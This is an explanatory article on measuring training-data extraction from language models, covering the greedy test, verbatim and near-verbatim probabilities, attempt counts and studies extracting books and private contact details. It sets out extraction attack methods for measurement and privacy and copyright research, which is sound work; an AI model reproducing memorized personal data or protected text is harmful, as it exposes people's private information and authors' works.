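# Measuring the extraction of training data by the total probability of near-duplicate continuations

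## What it means to extract training text from a language model

Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers train these models on very large collections of documents, from which the models mostly learn general patterns of language. But they also memorize some passages, and a model given the opening of one may produce the rest word for word. Researchers call this *training-data extraction*.

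The usual way to measure extraction is to generate one continuation and check whether it matches the true text exactly. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) proposed a more tolerant measure, which adds up the probabilities of all continuations close enough to the true text and counts the text as extractable when the sum reaches a chosen minimum.

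### Tokens and decoding schemes

Language models handle text in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Llama 1, which Meta released in 2023, has 32,000. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that 50 tokens of the training data for GPT-Neo, an older family of open models, averaged about 25 words, or 127 characters.

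Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the probabilities sum to 1. These probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. To generate text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence to get the next distribution. Fifty rounds produce a 50-token *continuation*. Each pick affects all the later ones because the model computes each distribution from all the preceding text, including its own output.

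The rule for picking is the *decoding scheme*. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and, to keep the numbers small, that only five tokens have any probability. Four common schemes would change the distribution like this (rounded):

| Next token | Model's own distribution | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
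| floor | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| sofa | 0.15 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.17 |
| roof | 0.07 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| moon | 0.03 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. The other schemes draw each token at random. *Temperature* divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. T = 1 changes nothing, a higher T flattens the distribution, and a lower T sharpens it. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Setting T = 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1.

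*Top-k decoding* keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales. With k = 2, it keeps "mat" and "floor", whose probabilities sum to 0.75, so each is divided by 0.75. *Nucleus sampling*, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.8, "mat" and "floor" are not enough, so it also keeps "sofa". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling because a fixed k is too small where many next words would be reasonable and too large where only one or two would.

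Most work on extraction probabilities uses top-k sampling with k = 40 and T = 1. Any token outside the top 40 then has a probability of exactly zero, so a passage that needs such a token at any point can't be generated, however often someone tries.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable passage. A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose "mat" has probability 0.5 and "floor" has 0.25. The most probable token after "mat" has probability 0.3, and the most probable token after "floor" has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "mat", even though the best two-token continuation starting with "mat" has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the best one starting with "floor" has 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Holtzman and colleagues note that finding the most probable long passage isn't computationally feasible, but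 greedy decoding approximates it with little compute.

### Memorization and extraction

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Memorization* means that the weights encode information about a particular training text. *Extraction* means that the text appears in an output. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) treats memorization as the broader notion, because it includes text that can be recovered from the model by any means, whereas extraction includes only text that the model generates.

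Extraction is evidence of memorization, at least for passages long and distinctive enough that a good model couldn't have predicted them without having seen them. But Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a model's weights can encode a passage that no prompt reliably brings out. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show that the text was absent from the training data, or that the model retained nothing of it.

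In 2022, Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with passages from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens. It did so for 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of prompt, and for 65% when given 450. The sample deliberately over-represented text that occurs many times in the data, so neither figure is a rate for the data as a whole. Since the weights were the same throughout, the longer prompts only made more of their content accessible.

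### The greedy extraction test

The standard test, which the literature also calls *discoverable extraction*, goes as follows.

1. Take 100 consecutive tokens from a document in the model's training data.
2. Split them into a 50-token *prefix* and a 50-token *target suffix*.
3. Give the model the prefix alone and generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
4. Compare the output with the target suffix. If all 50 tokens agree, the passage counts as extracted. Otherwise it doesn't.

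Repeating this test over a sample of passages gives an extraction rate. Researchers use the test, as do AI companies in their reports on new models, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues describe in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Cooper and colleagues recently ran it on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. The model reproduced 37 of them (0.74%).

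The tester here already has the training text, so the test measures what could leak to someone who supplies the right opening, which an outsider may not know. The test also suits models that continue a text better than chatbots, which tend to reply to a prompt instead of continuing it.

### How the test came about

Researchers developed the test between 2020 and 2022 on models that are tiny by 2026 standards, so the percentages from those years are not estimates for current systems.

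Research on extracting training text started with an attack that needed no access to the training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had memorized some of its training text. Many researchers had assumed that large models memorized almost nothing, because models like GPT-2 predicted unseen text almost as well as their training text, but that comparison was an average and hid the exceptions. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, ranked them by six measures designed to detect memorized text, and selected 1,800 for inspection. Web searches and a check by OpenAI against the original training data confirmed that 604 of these were memorized. Much of the memorized text was news, log files and licences, but 16 of the samples contained private individuals' contact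 details.

The same paper defined a string as extractable if some prefix makes it the model's most probable continuation. Nobody can compute the most probable continuation except at very short lengths, so the definition allows a practical method, such as greedy decoding, to be used instead. The standard test still makes this substitution.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) linked much of the copying to repetition in the training data. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web pages, and generated 100,000 samples with no prompt. Between 1.5% and 2% of the generated tokens belonged to 50-token runs copied exactly from C4. When they removed duplicates from C4 and trained again, the share fell to between 0.1% and 0.3%.

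Later papers often cite Lee and colleagues as a source of the greedy test, but their own prompted experiment was less strict. They used 32-token prompts and top-k sampling with k = 50, and counted a continuation as a copy if its edit distance from the true text was less than a fifth of the length. This early experiment therefore accepted near-duplicates, while much of the later work required exact matches, which take less computation to study when extraction is measured by probability.

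Under the greedy test, as worded in the 2022 paper by Carlini and colleagues, a string s is *extractable with k tokens of context* if the training data contains a k-token string p directly followed by s, and the model produces s when given p under greedy decoding. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model outputs it when given the first four words.

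"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" concluded that at least 1% of The Pile, the 825-gigabyte dataset used to train GPT-J, was extractable from that model. It could estimate a fraction because it started from the training data. The 2020 attack on GPT-2 could only count the passages it found, which gave a lower bound of 0.00000015%. Extraction also rose with model size and with the number of times a passage occurred in the data.

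### Why leaked text matters

The GPT-2 paper by Carlini and colleagues separates two privacy harms. The first is a breach of secrecy. If a developer trains a model on confidential text, such as the private emails behind Gmail's autocomplete, any unique snippet the model outputs is a leak. The second is a violation of *contextual integrity*, the idea that information shared for one purpose shouldn't surface in a setting its owner never intended. One GPT-2 output gave a person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number. The person had posted these details publicly as contact information for a software project, but a text generator still shouldn't reveal them to strangers. This kind of harm can happen in ordinary use, without an attacker.

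An output that reproduces a protected work is a copy for copyright purposes. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues argue that the model itself may also count as an infringing copy under US law if its weights encode the work. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. Cooper and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when prompted with the book's first few words.

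The copyright questions were unsettled when Ahmed and colleagues reviewed them in January 2026. In two US cases, judges had held that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, with limitations, and had noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction of their works. A German court had found in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that extracted outputs and memorized text in the weights can both infringe copyright, but that ruling was under appeal.

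In either field, much depends on how closely the leaked text matches the original and how often the model produces it, and the greedy test measures both poorly.

### What the greedy test misses

The test requires an exact match, so a passage with one wrong token in fifty fails. Carlini and colleagues looked at sequences that GPT-J failed to reproduce even though they occur thousands of times in The Pile. Many of the model's outputs were mostly correct and differed only in characters that don't affect the meaning. A home address with a different line break would also fail the test, but the person who lives there would presumably still consider it leaked.

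It also checks only one output. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) examined how Pythia 12B, another open model, predicted a single passage token by token. The correct token was the model's top choice for the first 36 tokens of the target suffix, but ranked second at the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore took the wrong token and never returned to the text, although every remaining correct token would have ranked first if the 37th had been correct. Under top-k sampling, the model produces the whole suffix with probability 16.2%, or about once in six attempts. Someone trying to extract a card number could easily make six attempts and check each candidate by other means.

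The 2022 paper tested whether its choice of decoding mattered. Replacing greedy decoding with beam search, which tracks many candidate continuations and returns the best, raised extraction by just under 2 percentage points on average. This gives some reassurance that greedy decoding is adequate for finding one good output. The paper left out repeated sampling because random sampling favours novel text, so the comparison doesn't show how much repeated sampling would extract.

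A passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows both problems. Cooper and colleagues gave its prefix to Llama 1 13B. The greedy continuation, which has probability 0.1477 under top-k sampling, differs slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so the test counts the passage as not extracted. The exact text has probability 0.1431, so sampling would produce it about one time in seven. Greedy decoding assigns every continuation a probability of 0 or 1, so this passage gets 0, the same as one the model would never produce.

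## The probability of generating the exact training text

The greedy test gives the *Gatsby* passage a 0, but the model's next-token distributions also determine how often sampling would produce it. The *verbatim probability* of a passage z, written p_z, is the probability that the model, given the prefix, generates exactly the target suffix under a stated decoding scheme.

### Computing p_z without generating anything

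Like any passage's probability, p_z is a product of token probabilities. With the tokens of the target suffix written s₁ to s₅₀:

p_z = Pr(s₁ | prefix) × Pr(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × Pr(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the token's probability after the decoding scheme has rescaled the distribution.

A product of fifty numbers below 1 is usually tiny. If each correct token in a 50-token suffix has probability 0.9, p_z is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. For a 100-token suffix with the same token probabilities, p_z is about 0.00003. For a 50-token suffix to reach the *Gatsby* passage's p_z of 0.1431, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be about 0.96. Text outside a model's training data is rarely that predictable for fifty tokens in a row.

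Every factor in the product depends on the true text and not on anything the model generates, so the tester can give the model the whole 100-token passage at once. In a single forward pass (one run of the network), the model computes a next-token distribution at every position, each based only on the tokens before it. For each token in the suffix, the software applies the decoding scheme to the logits that predict it, looks up the token's probability, and adds the logarithm of that probability to a running total. Adding logarithms avoids the rounding problems of multiplying many small numbers. Exponentiating the total gives p_z. Researchers call this method *teacher forcing* because the model always continues from the correct token, even if it would have picked a different one.

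Hayes and colleagues, who introduced the measure, ran the model one token at a time. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues pointed out that one pass is enough. This makes p_z faster to compute than the greedy test, which has to generate 50 tokens in sequence. With four GPUs, they scored 10,000 passages on a 1-billion-parameter model in two and a half minutes. The same logits give p_z for other decoding schemes and for other splits between prefix and suffix. The method requires access to the logits, so someone who sees only a chatbot's replies has to sample repeatedly and count the matches.

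### Greedy decoding and single samples

Greedy decoding is top-k decoding with k = 1, so p_z is 1 if the target token ranks first at all 50 positions and 0 otherwise. The greedy test is therefore a special case of p_z that ignores how probable the top tokens were, which can cause both false positives and false negatives.

A second-ranked token can lead to a more probable text than the top-ranked token, as "floor" does in the earlier example. In an extreme hypothetical case from Cooper and colleagues, the greedy continuation has a probability of about 10^−98, while a text that starts with the second-ranked token has a probability of about 0.006.

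Hayes and colleagues prompted Pythia 12B with the start of a Wikipedia article about the Japanese handball player Yoshihiro Nikawadori. The greedy continuation placed him at the Summer Olympics in 1984 instead of 1988, the year in the article. Under top-k sampling, the model produces the exact text, including the correct year, about 9% of the time.

The opposite error occurs when the correct token always ranks first but its probability is well below 1. If each correct token in a 50-token passage has probability 0.8, greedy decoding reproduces the passage exactly, yet p_z under sampling is 0.8^50, or about 0.000014. A user who samples would get the passage about once in 70,000 attempts.

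Another option is to draw one sample per passage and check whether it matches the training text, which happens with probability p_z. Over a large set of passages, the fraction of samples that match is a fair estimate of the average p_z, but one sample per passage doesn't reliably identify which passages are at risk.

### When p_z is exactly zero

Under top-k decoding with k = 40, p_z is zero if any of a suffix's 50 tokens is outside the top 40, however probable the other 49 are. When Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 passages from its training data, about 9,000 of the suffixes had a p_z of zero. Even if each token independently had a 95% chance of being in the top 40, only about 8% (0.95^50) of 50-token suffixes would have a nonzero p_z.

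These zeros come from the decoding scheme. Sampling from the model's full distribution would give every suffix some chance of appearing, though often a negligible one. Increasing k can raise or lower p_z. It may admit a token that the suffix needs, which makes a zero p_z positive, but it also spreads the probability over more tokens, which lowers p_z for suffixes that were already possible.

### How many attempts it takes

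People can send the same prompt many times. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p_z, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p_z)^n. Hayes and colleagues call a passage *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if n attempts produce the exact suffix at least once with probability p or more:

1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p

Solving for n gives the number of attempts needed, for any p_z strictly between 0 and 1:

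n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For the *Gatsby* passage, and for a passage with p_z = 0.001, this gives:

| Chance of at least one exact copy (p) | Attempts if p_z = 0.1431 | Attempts if p_z = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 693 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 2,302 |
| 0.999 | 45 | 6,905 |

Generating the first exact copy takes 1/p_z attempts on average, which is about 7 for the first passage and 1,000 for the second. After that many attempts, there is still about a one in three chance of having no copy.

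To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B, and the observed frequencies matched the predictions. They recommend no values for n and p, because a developer might accept that a stock phrase is easy to extract but not that a phone number is. They suggest that a developer could, for example, estimate how many queries an attacker could make and ensure that extraction takes more, if necessary by limiting the rate of queries.

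### What repeated attempts add to the greedy rate

Hayes and colleagues ran their main experiments on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of office correspondence in The Pile. They used the standard prefix and suffix lengths and top-k decoding with k = 40. They counted only exact matches, although they also defined a variant that accepts near matches. The maximum rate in this table is the share of passages with p_z above zero, meaning those that sampling would eventually produce given unlimited attempts.

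| Model | Greedy rate | Maximum rate under top-k |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.76% | 5.27% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

Hayes and colleagues conclude that the greedy rate understates extraction more for larger models. This is true in percentage points, since the gap between the maximum and the greedy rate grows from 4.5 to 13. But the ratio of the maximum to the greedy rate falls from about seven for the two smaller models to about five for the largest.

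Few attackers could come close to the maximum. With Pythia 2.8B, the (n, p) rate only approaches the greedy rate of 1.3% after about 17 attempts per passage if p = 0.5, or about 169 if p = 0.999. Both correspond to a p_z of about 0.04, so roughly 1.3% of the passages had a p_z at least that high. Someone with fewer than ten attempts who wants to be nearly certain of success would extract almost nothing, so the greedy rates in model reports overstate what that person could extract. Larger models take fewer attempts. At p = 0.9, the (n, p) rate passes the greedy rate after about 150 attempts for Pythia 1B and 40 for Pythia 12B.

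The choice of measure can also change which of two models looks riskier. Pythia 1B has a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo has the higher (n, p) rate at every number of attempts.

Hayes and colleagues varied the decoding scheme for Pythia 2.8B and found that more random sampling generally gave a lower extraction rate with few attempts and a higher one with many. With a single attempt and p = 0.1, top-k sampling with k = 2 gave a rate of about 1.5%, while k = 40 and k = 80 fell below the greedy rate but overtook it as the number of attempts grew. Nucleus sampling and temperature showed similar trends.

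The Pythia models also had lower rates on Wikipedia than on the Enron emails, and higher rates on computer code from GitHub. To study repetition, Hayes and colleagues used phone numbers that occur several times in The Pile, with each number as the target and the text before it as the prompt. Both the greedy and the (n, p) rates rose with the number of repetitions, and the gap between them widened.

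With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage it never memorized. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset outside its training data. At p = 0.9 and 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of these emails were extractable, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. This suggests that most matches on training data reflect memorization, though spam and office emails may not be equally predictable.

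More than half of the passages counted in the 9.04% maximum are missing from the 4.4%, which means the model would produce each of them less than once in about 200,000 attempts.

### Choosing a minimum probability

An (n, p) criterion is equivalent to the single cutoff p_z ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). Cooper and colleagues therefore set the cutoff directly in their study of books, counting a passage as extracted if p_z ≥ τ_min, where τ_min is the *minimum extraction probability*. The later paper by Cooper and colleagues on near-duplicates uses the same rule for exact matches.

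They chose τ_min = 0.001, which for a 50-token suffix requires an average token probability of about 0.87. This threshold excludes some passages that pass the greedy test, such as the passage whose correct tokens each had probability 0.8 and whose total probability is well below 0.001.

If the cutoff is too low, lucky guesses would count as memorization. To test a cutoff of 0.001, Cooper and colleagues ran over 300 experiments of two kinds, measuring p_z on text that the models could not have memorized.

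The first kind used Phi 4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model whose developers say they did not train it on whole copyrighted books. Cooper and colleagues ran it on copyrighted books, including Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Apart from the copyright notice, only four places in that book had passages that reached a probability of 0.001. One was a list of page numbers, and the others were quotations from the King James Bible, a Malcolm X speech and Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Cooper and colleagues found every passage they extracted from Phi 4 in multiple places online, so the training data probably included those passages from sources other than the books. They call this evidence indicative but not definitive.

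The second kind is cleaner, because it used four books published in 2025, after the release of all the models tested. Llama 3.1 70B was tested on about 62,000 overlapping passages from one of them, Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice, no suffix had a p_z as high as 10^−15, even when the model received 800 tokens of the book as a prefix. Several passages in another book, the memoir *Careless People*, had a p_z above 0.001, but these were quotations from older sources. For example, its epigraph comes from *The Great Gatsby* and had a p_z of 0.028 under Llama 3.1 70B.

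A threshold of 0.001 is very cautious for distinctive prose, and it excludes many passages that the models probably memorized. Cooper and colleagues later used non-training books to calibrate thresholds for the same Llama model, and got values between 10^−27 and 10^−21. But formulaic text, such as the copyright notice of a new book, can pass 0.001 because its wording is so common, even if the model has never seen that book.

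The cutoff serves a scientific purpose, and Cooper and colleagues note that copyright law may require a different one. At p_z = 0.001, a person would get one exact copy per 1,000 outputs on average, with no indication of which output was correct. But if a million users each sent the prefix once, about 1,000 of them would receive the text.

### Measuring whole books

With this rule, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They chose half of the books at random and picked the rest by hand, including bestsellers and works by authors who were suing Meta. They took a 100-token passage starting every ten characters in each book, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

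Averages over the whole collection were low. In random samples from Books3, the share of passages with p_z ≥ 0.001 ranged from under 0.2% for Phi 4 to about 0.6% for Llama 3.1 70B. But such averages hide large differences between books. To measure these, Cooper and colleagues computed *extraction coverage*, the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one suffix whose p_z reaches a given level. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

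| Model | p_z ≥ 0.01 | p_z ≥ 0.1 | p_z ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

All three models had Books3 in their training data. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, stayed below 0.4% at these levels for every model. For most of the 200 books, coverage was closer to that of Kadrey's novel than to that of *Harry Potter*. Coverage evidently depends on training choices as well as model size. At the 0.001 cutoff, Llama 3.1 70B had 49.1% coverage of *The Alchemist*, while the similarly large Qwen 2.5 72B had 5.8%.

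Coverage is higher than an ordinary extraction rate because each character falls within many overlapping suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them passes. Coverage also depends on prefix length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, extending the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

High coverage shows that a model can reproduce a book in pieces, given the true text before each piece. To test whether a model could generate a whole book without that help, Cooper and colleagues started Llama 3.1 70B with only the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the opening of *Harry Potter*. They generated 50 tokens at a time with beam search and fed each output back in as context. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they inserted the next chapter heading whenever it did. This produced a near-copy of the whole 304-page book, with a similarity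 score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in white space, capitalization and the underscores that mark italics, and any one of them would make a 50-token suffix fail an exact match.

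## Adding up the probabilities of near-duplicate continuations

The verbatim probability p_z includes only the exact text, so a copy with a missing comma is excluded. Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore add up the probabilities of all continuations close enough to the target suffix.

### The near-match set and its total

The measure requires a distance between token sequences and a *tolerance*, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest distance from the target suffix at which a continuation still counts as a match. The *near-match set* contains every continuation within the tolerance. All its members have the same number of tokens as the target suffix, which is itself a member at distance 0. The *near-verbatim probability*, written p_z,ε, is the sum over this set:

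p_z,ε = Σ Pr(v | prefix), over all continuations v in the near-match set

Like p_z, each term is a product of token probabilities under the chosen decoding scheme. A passage counts as extractable if p_z,ε ≥ τ_min. Cooper and colleagues keep τ_min at 0.001 and use ε = 5 in their main experiments.

The probabilities can be added because each run of the sampler produces exactly one 50-token sequence, which makes the continuations mutually exclusive. The chance of getting any member of the set is therefore the sum of the members' separate chances. Like p_z, the total is a probability per run, so a total of 0.1 means that one output in ten will be a near match on average. Counting only the most probable near match would understate the risk whenever the model spreads its probability over several versions of the text.

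A model can also generate the same text with different tokens. For example, it might generate "carelessness" as "careless" and "ness", or as "care", "less" and "ness". The probability p_z covers only the token sequence that the tester used for the target suffix. The near-verbatim probability includes the other sequences if they are within the tolerance. This doesn't count anything twice, since each token sequence is a separate outcome.

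At ε = 0 the near-match set contains only the target suffix, so p_z,ε equals p_z. Raising ε can add continuations but never removes any, so the total never falls. A passage that is extractable under the exact rule therefore remains extractable at every tolerance. But at ε = 50 every 50-token continuation is a near match, so the total is 1 for every passage, including those not in the training data.

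The total can grow quickly even at small tolerances. Consider again a passage whose correct tokens each have probability 0.8. Suppose that the model always returns to the text after a wrong token, and that the correct tokens keep their probability of 0.8. If the distance is the number of wrong tokens, p_z,ε is the binomial probability of at most ε wrong tokens in 50:

| Tolerance (ε) | Near-verbatim probability |
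|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000014 |
| 1 | 0.00019 |
| 2 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0057 |
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.048 |

This hypothetical passage meets the 0.001 cutoff at ε = 2. At ε = 5, a user would get a near match about once in 21 attempts, compared with one exact copy in 70,000. A real model may not return to the text after a wrong token, in which case the total grows more slowly. A cutoff of 0.001 is easier to meet with a total than with an exact match, so tests of that cutoff on exact matches don't automatically apply to totals.

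### Hamming and Levenshtein distance

Cooper and colleagues use two standard distances, both counted in tokens. The *Hamming distance* is the number of positions at which two sequences differ. The *Levenshtein distance* is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn one sequence into the other.

The two can disagree sharply when a token is missing or added. Suppose the target suffix has seven tokens, and the model leaves out the comma and so has room for one more token at the end:

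| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target suffix | we | met | , | and | then | we | left |
| Continuation | we | met | and | then | we | left | . |

Every token after "met" has moved one place to the left, so the Hamming distance is 5. The Levenshtein distance is only 2, because deleting the comma and inserting a full stop at the end turns the target suffix into the continuation. If a suffix has 50 different tokens, moving the first one to the end gives a Hamming distance of 50 and a Levenshtein distance of 2.

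The Levenshtein distance between two sequences of equal length is never larger than the Hamming distance, because if they differ at r positions, r substitutions turn one into the other. Every continuation in the Hamming near-match set is therefore also in the Levenshtein set for the same ε, so the Levenshtein total is at least as large as the Hamming total.

At ε = 0 and ε = 1 the two sets are identical. A single insertion or deletion would change the length of the sequence, so the only possible single edit is a substitution, which both distances count as 1. An added or missing token requires at least two edits, because a second edit has to restore the length. A Levenshtein tolerance of 5 therefore allows at most two added tokens and one substitution.

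### The passage from *The Great Gatsby*

The *Gatsby* passage that the greedy test missed is the novel's remark about Tom and Daisy, the "careless people" who leave others to clean up their mess. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B the first 25 tokens, up to the word "retreated", and used the remaining 32 tokens as the target suffix. They then searched for probable continuations under top-k decoding with k = 40. These were the ten most probable ones they found:

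| Rank | Probability | Levenshtein distance | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 0.1477 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (exact text) | 0.1431 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0671 | 2 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.0535 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0409 | 3 | 22 |
| 6 | 0.0385 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0286 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.0214 | 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 0.0186 | 3 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.0119 | 1 | 1 |

All ten are effectively the same sentence with slightly different punctuation, and the greedy continuation misses the exact text by one token.

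The search returned 800 continuations. Adding up the probabilities of the near matches among them gives a lower bound on the near-verbatim probability, since the search may have missed others. This bound is 0.4681 at a Levenshtein tolerance of 1 and 0.7155 at a tolerance of 5. Someone who samples from this prompt would get Fitzgerald's exact words about one time in seven, and his words with at most trivial changes at least five times in seven.

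The ten continuations in the table account for 0.5713 of the 0.7155 total. The other 0.1442 comes from continuations that are each less probable than the tenth but together about as probable as the exact text. A tester who generated a few likely outputs and checked each one would miss this part of the risk.

Four of the ten continuations have a Levenshtein distance of 2 or 3 but a Hamming distance of 22. One added or missing token about a third of the way through a 32-token suffix produces this pattern, because it shifts nearly everything after it out of place. Together these four have a probability of 0.148, slightly more than the exact text. With Hamming distance and a tolerance of 5, none of them would count as near-duplicates, although a reader would hardly notice the change.

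### Four criteria for extraction

A tester can use greedy decoding or probabilities, and can require an exact match or accept a near one. This makes four criteria. The table applies them, with a Levenshtein tolerance of 5, to the *Gatsby* passage and to the passage for which Pythia 12B ranked only the 37th correct token second:

| Criterion | The passage is extracted if | *Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B | Pythia 12B passage |
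|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, exact | the greedy continuation equals the target suffix | No | No |
| Greedy, near | the greedy continuation is within ε of the target suffix | Yes (distance 1) | No (distance 8) |
| Probabilistic, exact | p_z ≥ τ_min | Yes (0.1431) | Yes (0.162) |
| Probabilistic, near | p_z,ε ≥ τ_min | Yes (at least 0.7155) | Yes (at least 0.162) |

If near matches count, the greedy test succeeds on *Gatsby*, because the greedy continuation returns to the text after its one error. The test still fails on the Pythia passage, where Hayes and colleagues report a token edit distance of 16% between the greedy continuation and the target suffix. That is 8 tokens in 50, more than the tolerance of 5.

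For a given ε, any suffix that meets an exact criterion also meets its near version. But a suffix can meet the greedy criteria without meeting the probabilistic near criterion. If every correct token in a 50-token suffix has probability 0.6, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix exactly, but its near-verbatim probability at ε = 5 would be only about 0.000003, even if the model returned to the text after every wrong token.

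### The size of the near-match set

Testing a greedy continuation for a near match costs almost nothing extra, because there is only one output to compare. The near-verbatim probability is much harder to compute because the near-match set is enormous. For Hamming distance, a suffix of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of members is:

Σ C(T, r) × (V − 1)^r, for r from 0 to ε

C(T, r) is the number of ways to choose which r of the T positions are wrong, and V − 1 is the number of wrong tokens available at each of them. With a 50-token suffix and Llama 1's vocabulary of 32,000, this gives:

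| Tolerance (ε) | Continuations in the Hamming set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,599,951 |
| 2 | about 1.25 × 10^12 |
| 5 | about 7 × 10^28 |

The Levenshtein set is at least as large. (Hayes and colleagues give a count of 39.2 million for exactly two substitutions, but their own formula also yields about 1.25 trillion.)

Computing p_z takes a single forward pass, but computing the total takes a separate pass for each near-duplicate, because each is a different text. At the speed Cooper and colleagues reached with a 1-billion-parameter model in their study of books, scoring every near-duplicate of a single passage at ε = 2 would take about 600 years.

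Most of this work would add almost nothing to the total. Replacing "the" with "jazz" in a famous sentence gives a near match at distance 1, but the model would practically never generate it. Top-k decoding rules out most such replacements by allowing only 40 tokens at each position, but up to about 2 × 10^14 continuations could remain at a Hamming tolerance of 5. Any practical method has to find the few that carry most of the probability, or estimate the total from samples.

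### Other ways to credit near matches

The idea of summing over near matches predates the 2026 paper. Hayes and colleagues defined an *(ε, n, p)* version of their measure, which puts the total in place of p_z in the condition for n attempts:

1 − (1 − p_z,ε)^n ≥ p

For the *Gatsby* passage at a Levenshtein tolerance of 5, two attempts are enough for a 90% chance of a near match, compared with 15 for an exact copy. Six are enough for a 99.9% chance, compared with 45.

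Hayes and colleagues left the choice of distance open. Besides Hamming and Levenshtein distance, they suggested edit distance divided by length, Jaccard distance (which measures how little two sets overlap), and a distance derived from BLEU. BLEU is a score between 0 and 1 from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Hayes and colleagues thought calculating the exact total would take too much computation.

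Earlier work had used BLEU to detect near-copies in single outputs. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2022 prompting experiment by Carlini and colleagues, but counted an output as memorized if its BLEU score against the true continuation was above 0.75. This test found up to twice as many memorized passages as the exact test.

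They chose the 0.75 threshold by looking at examples, and warn that it may both overcount and undercount. A human judge might not consider every output above it a copy. The factor of two was the largest increase they saw. The result is good evidence that exact matching misses a lot, but not a reliable estimate of how much. Because the test uses one output per passage, it can't show how often a user would get a near-copy.

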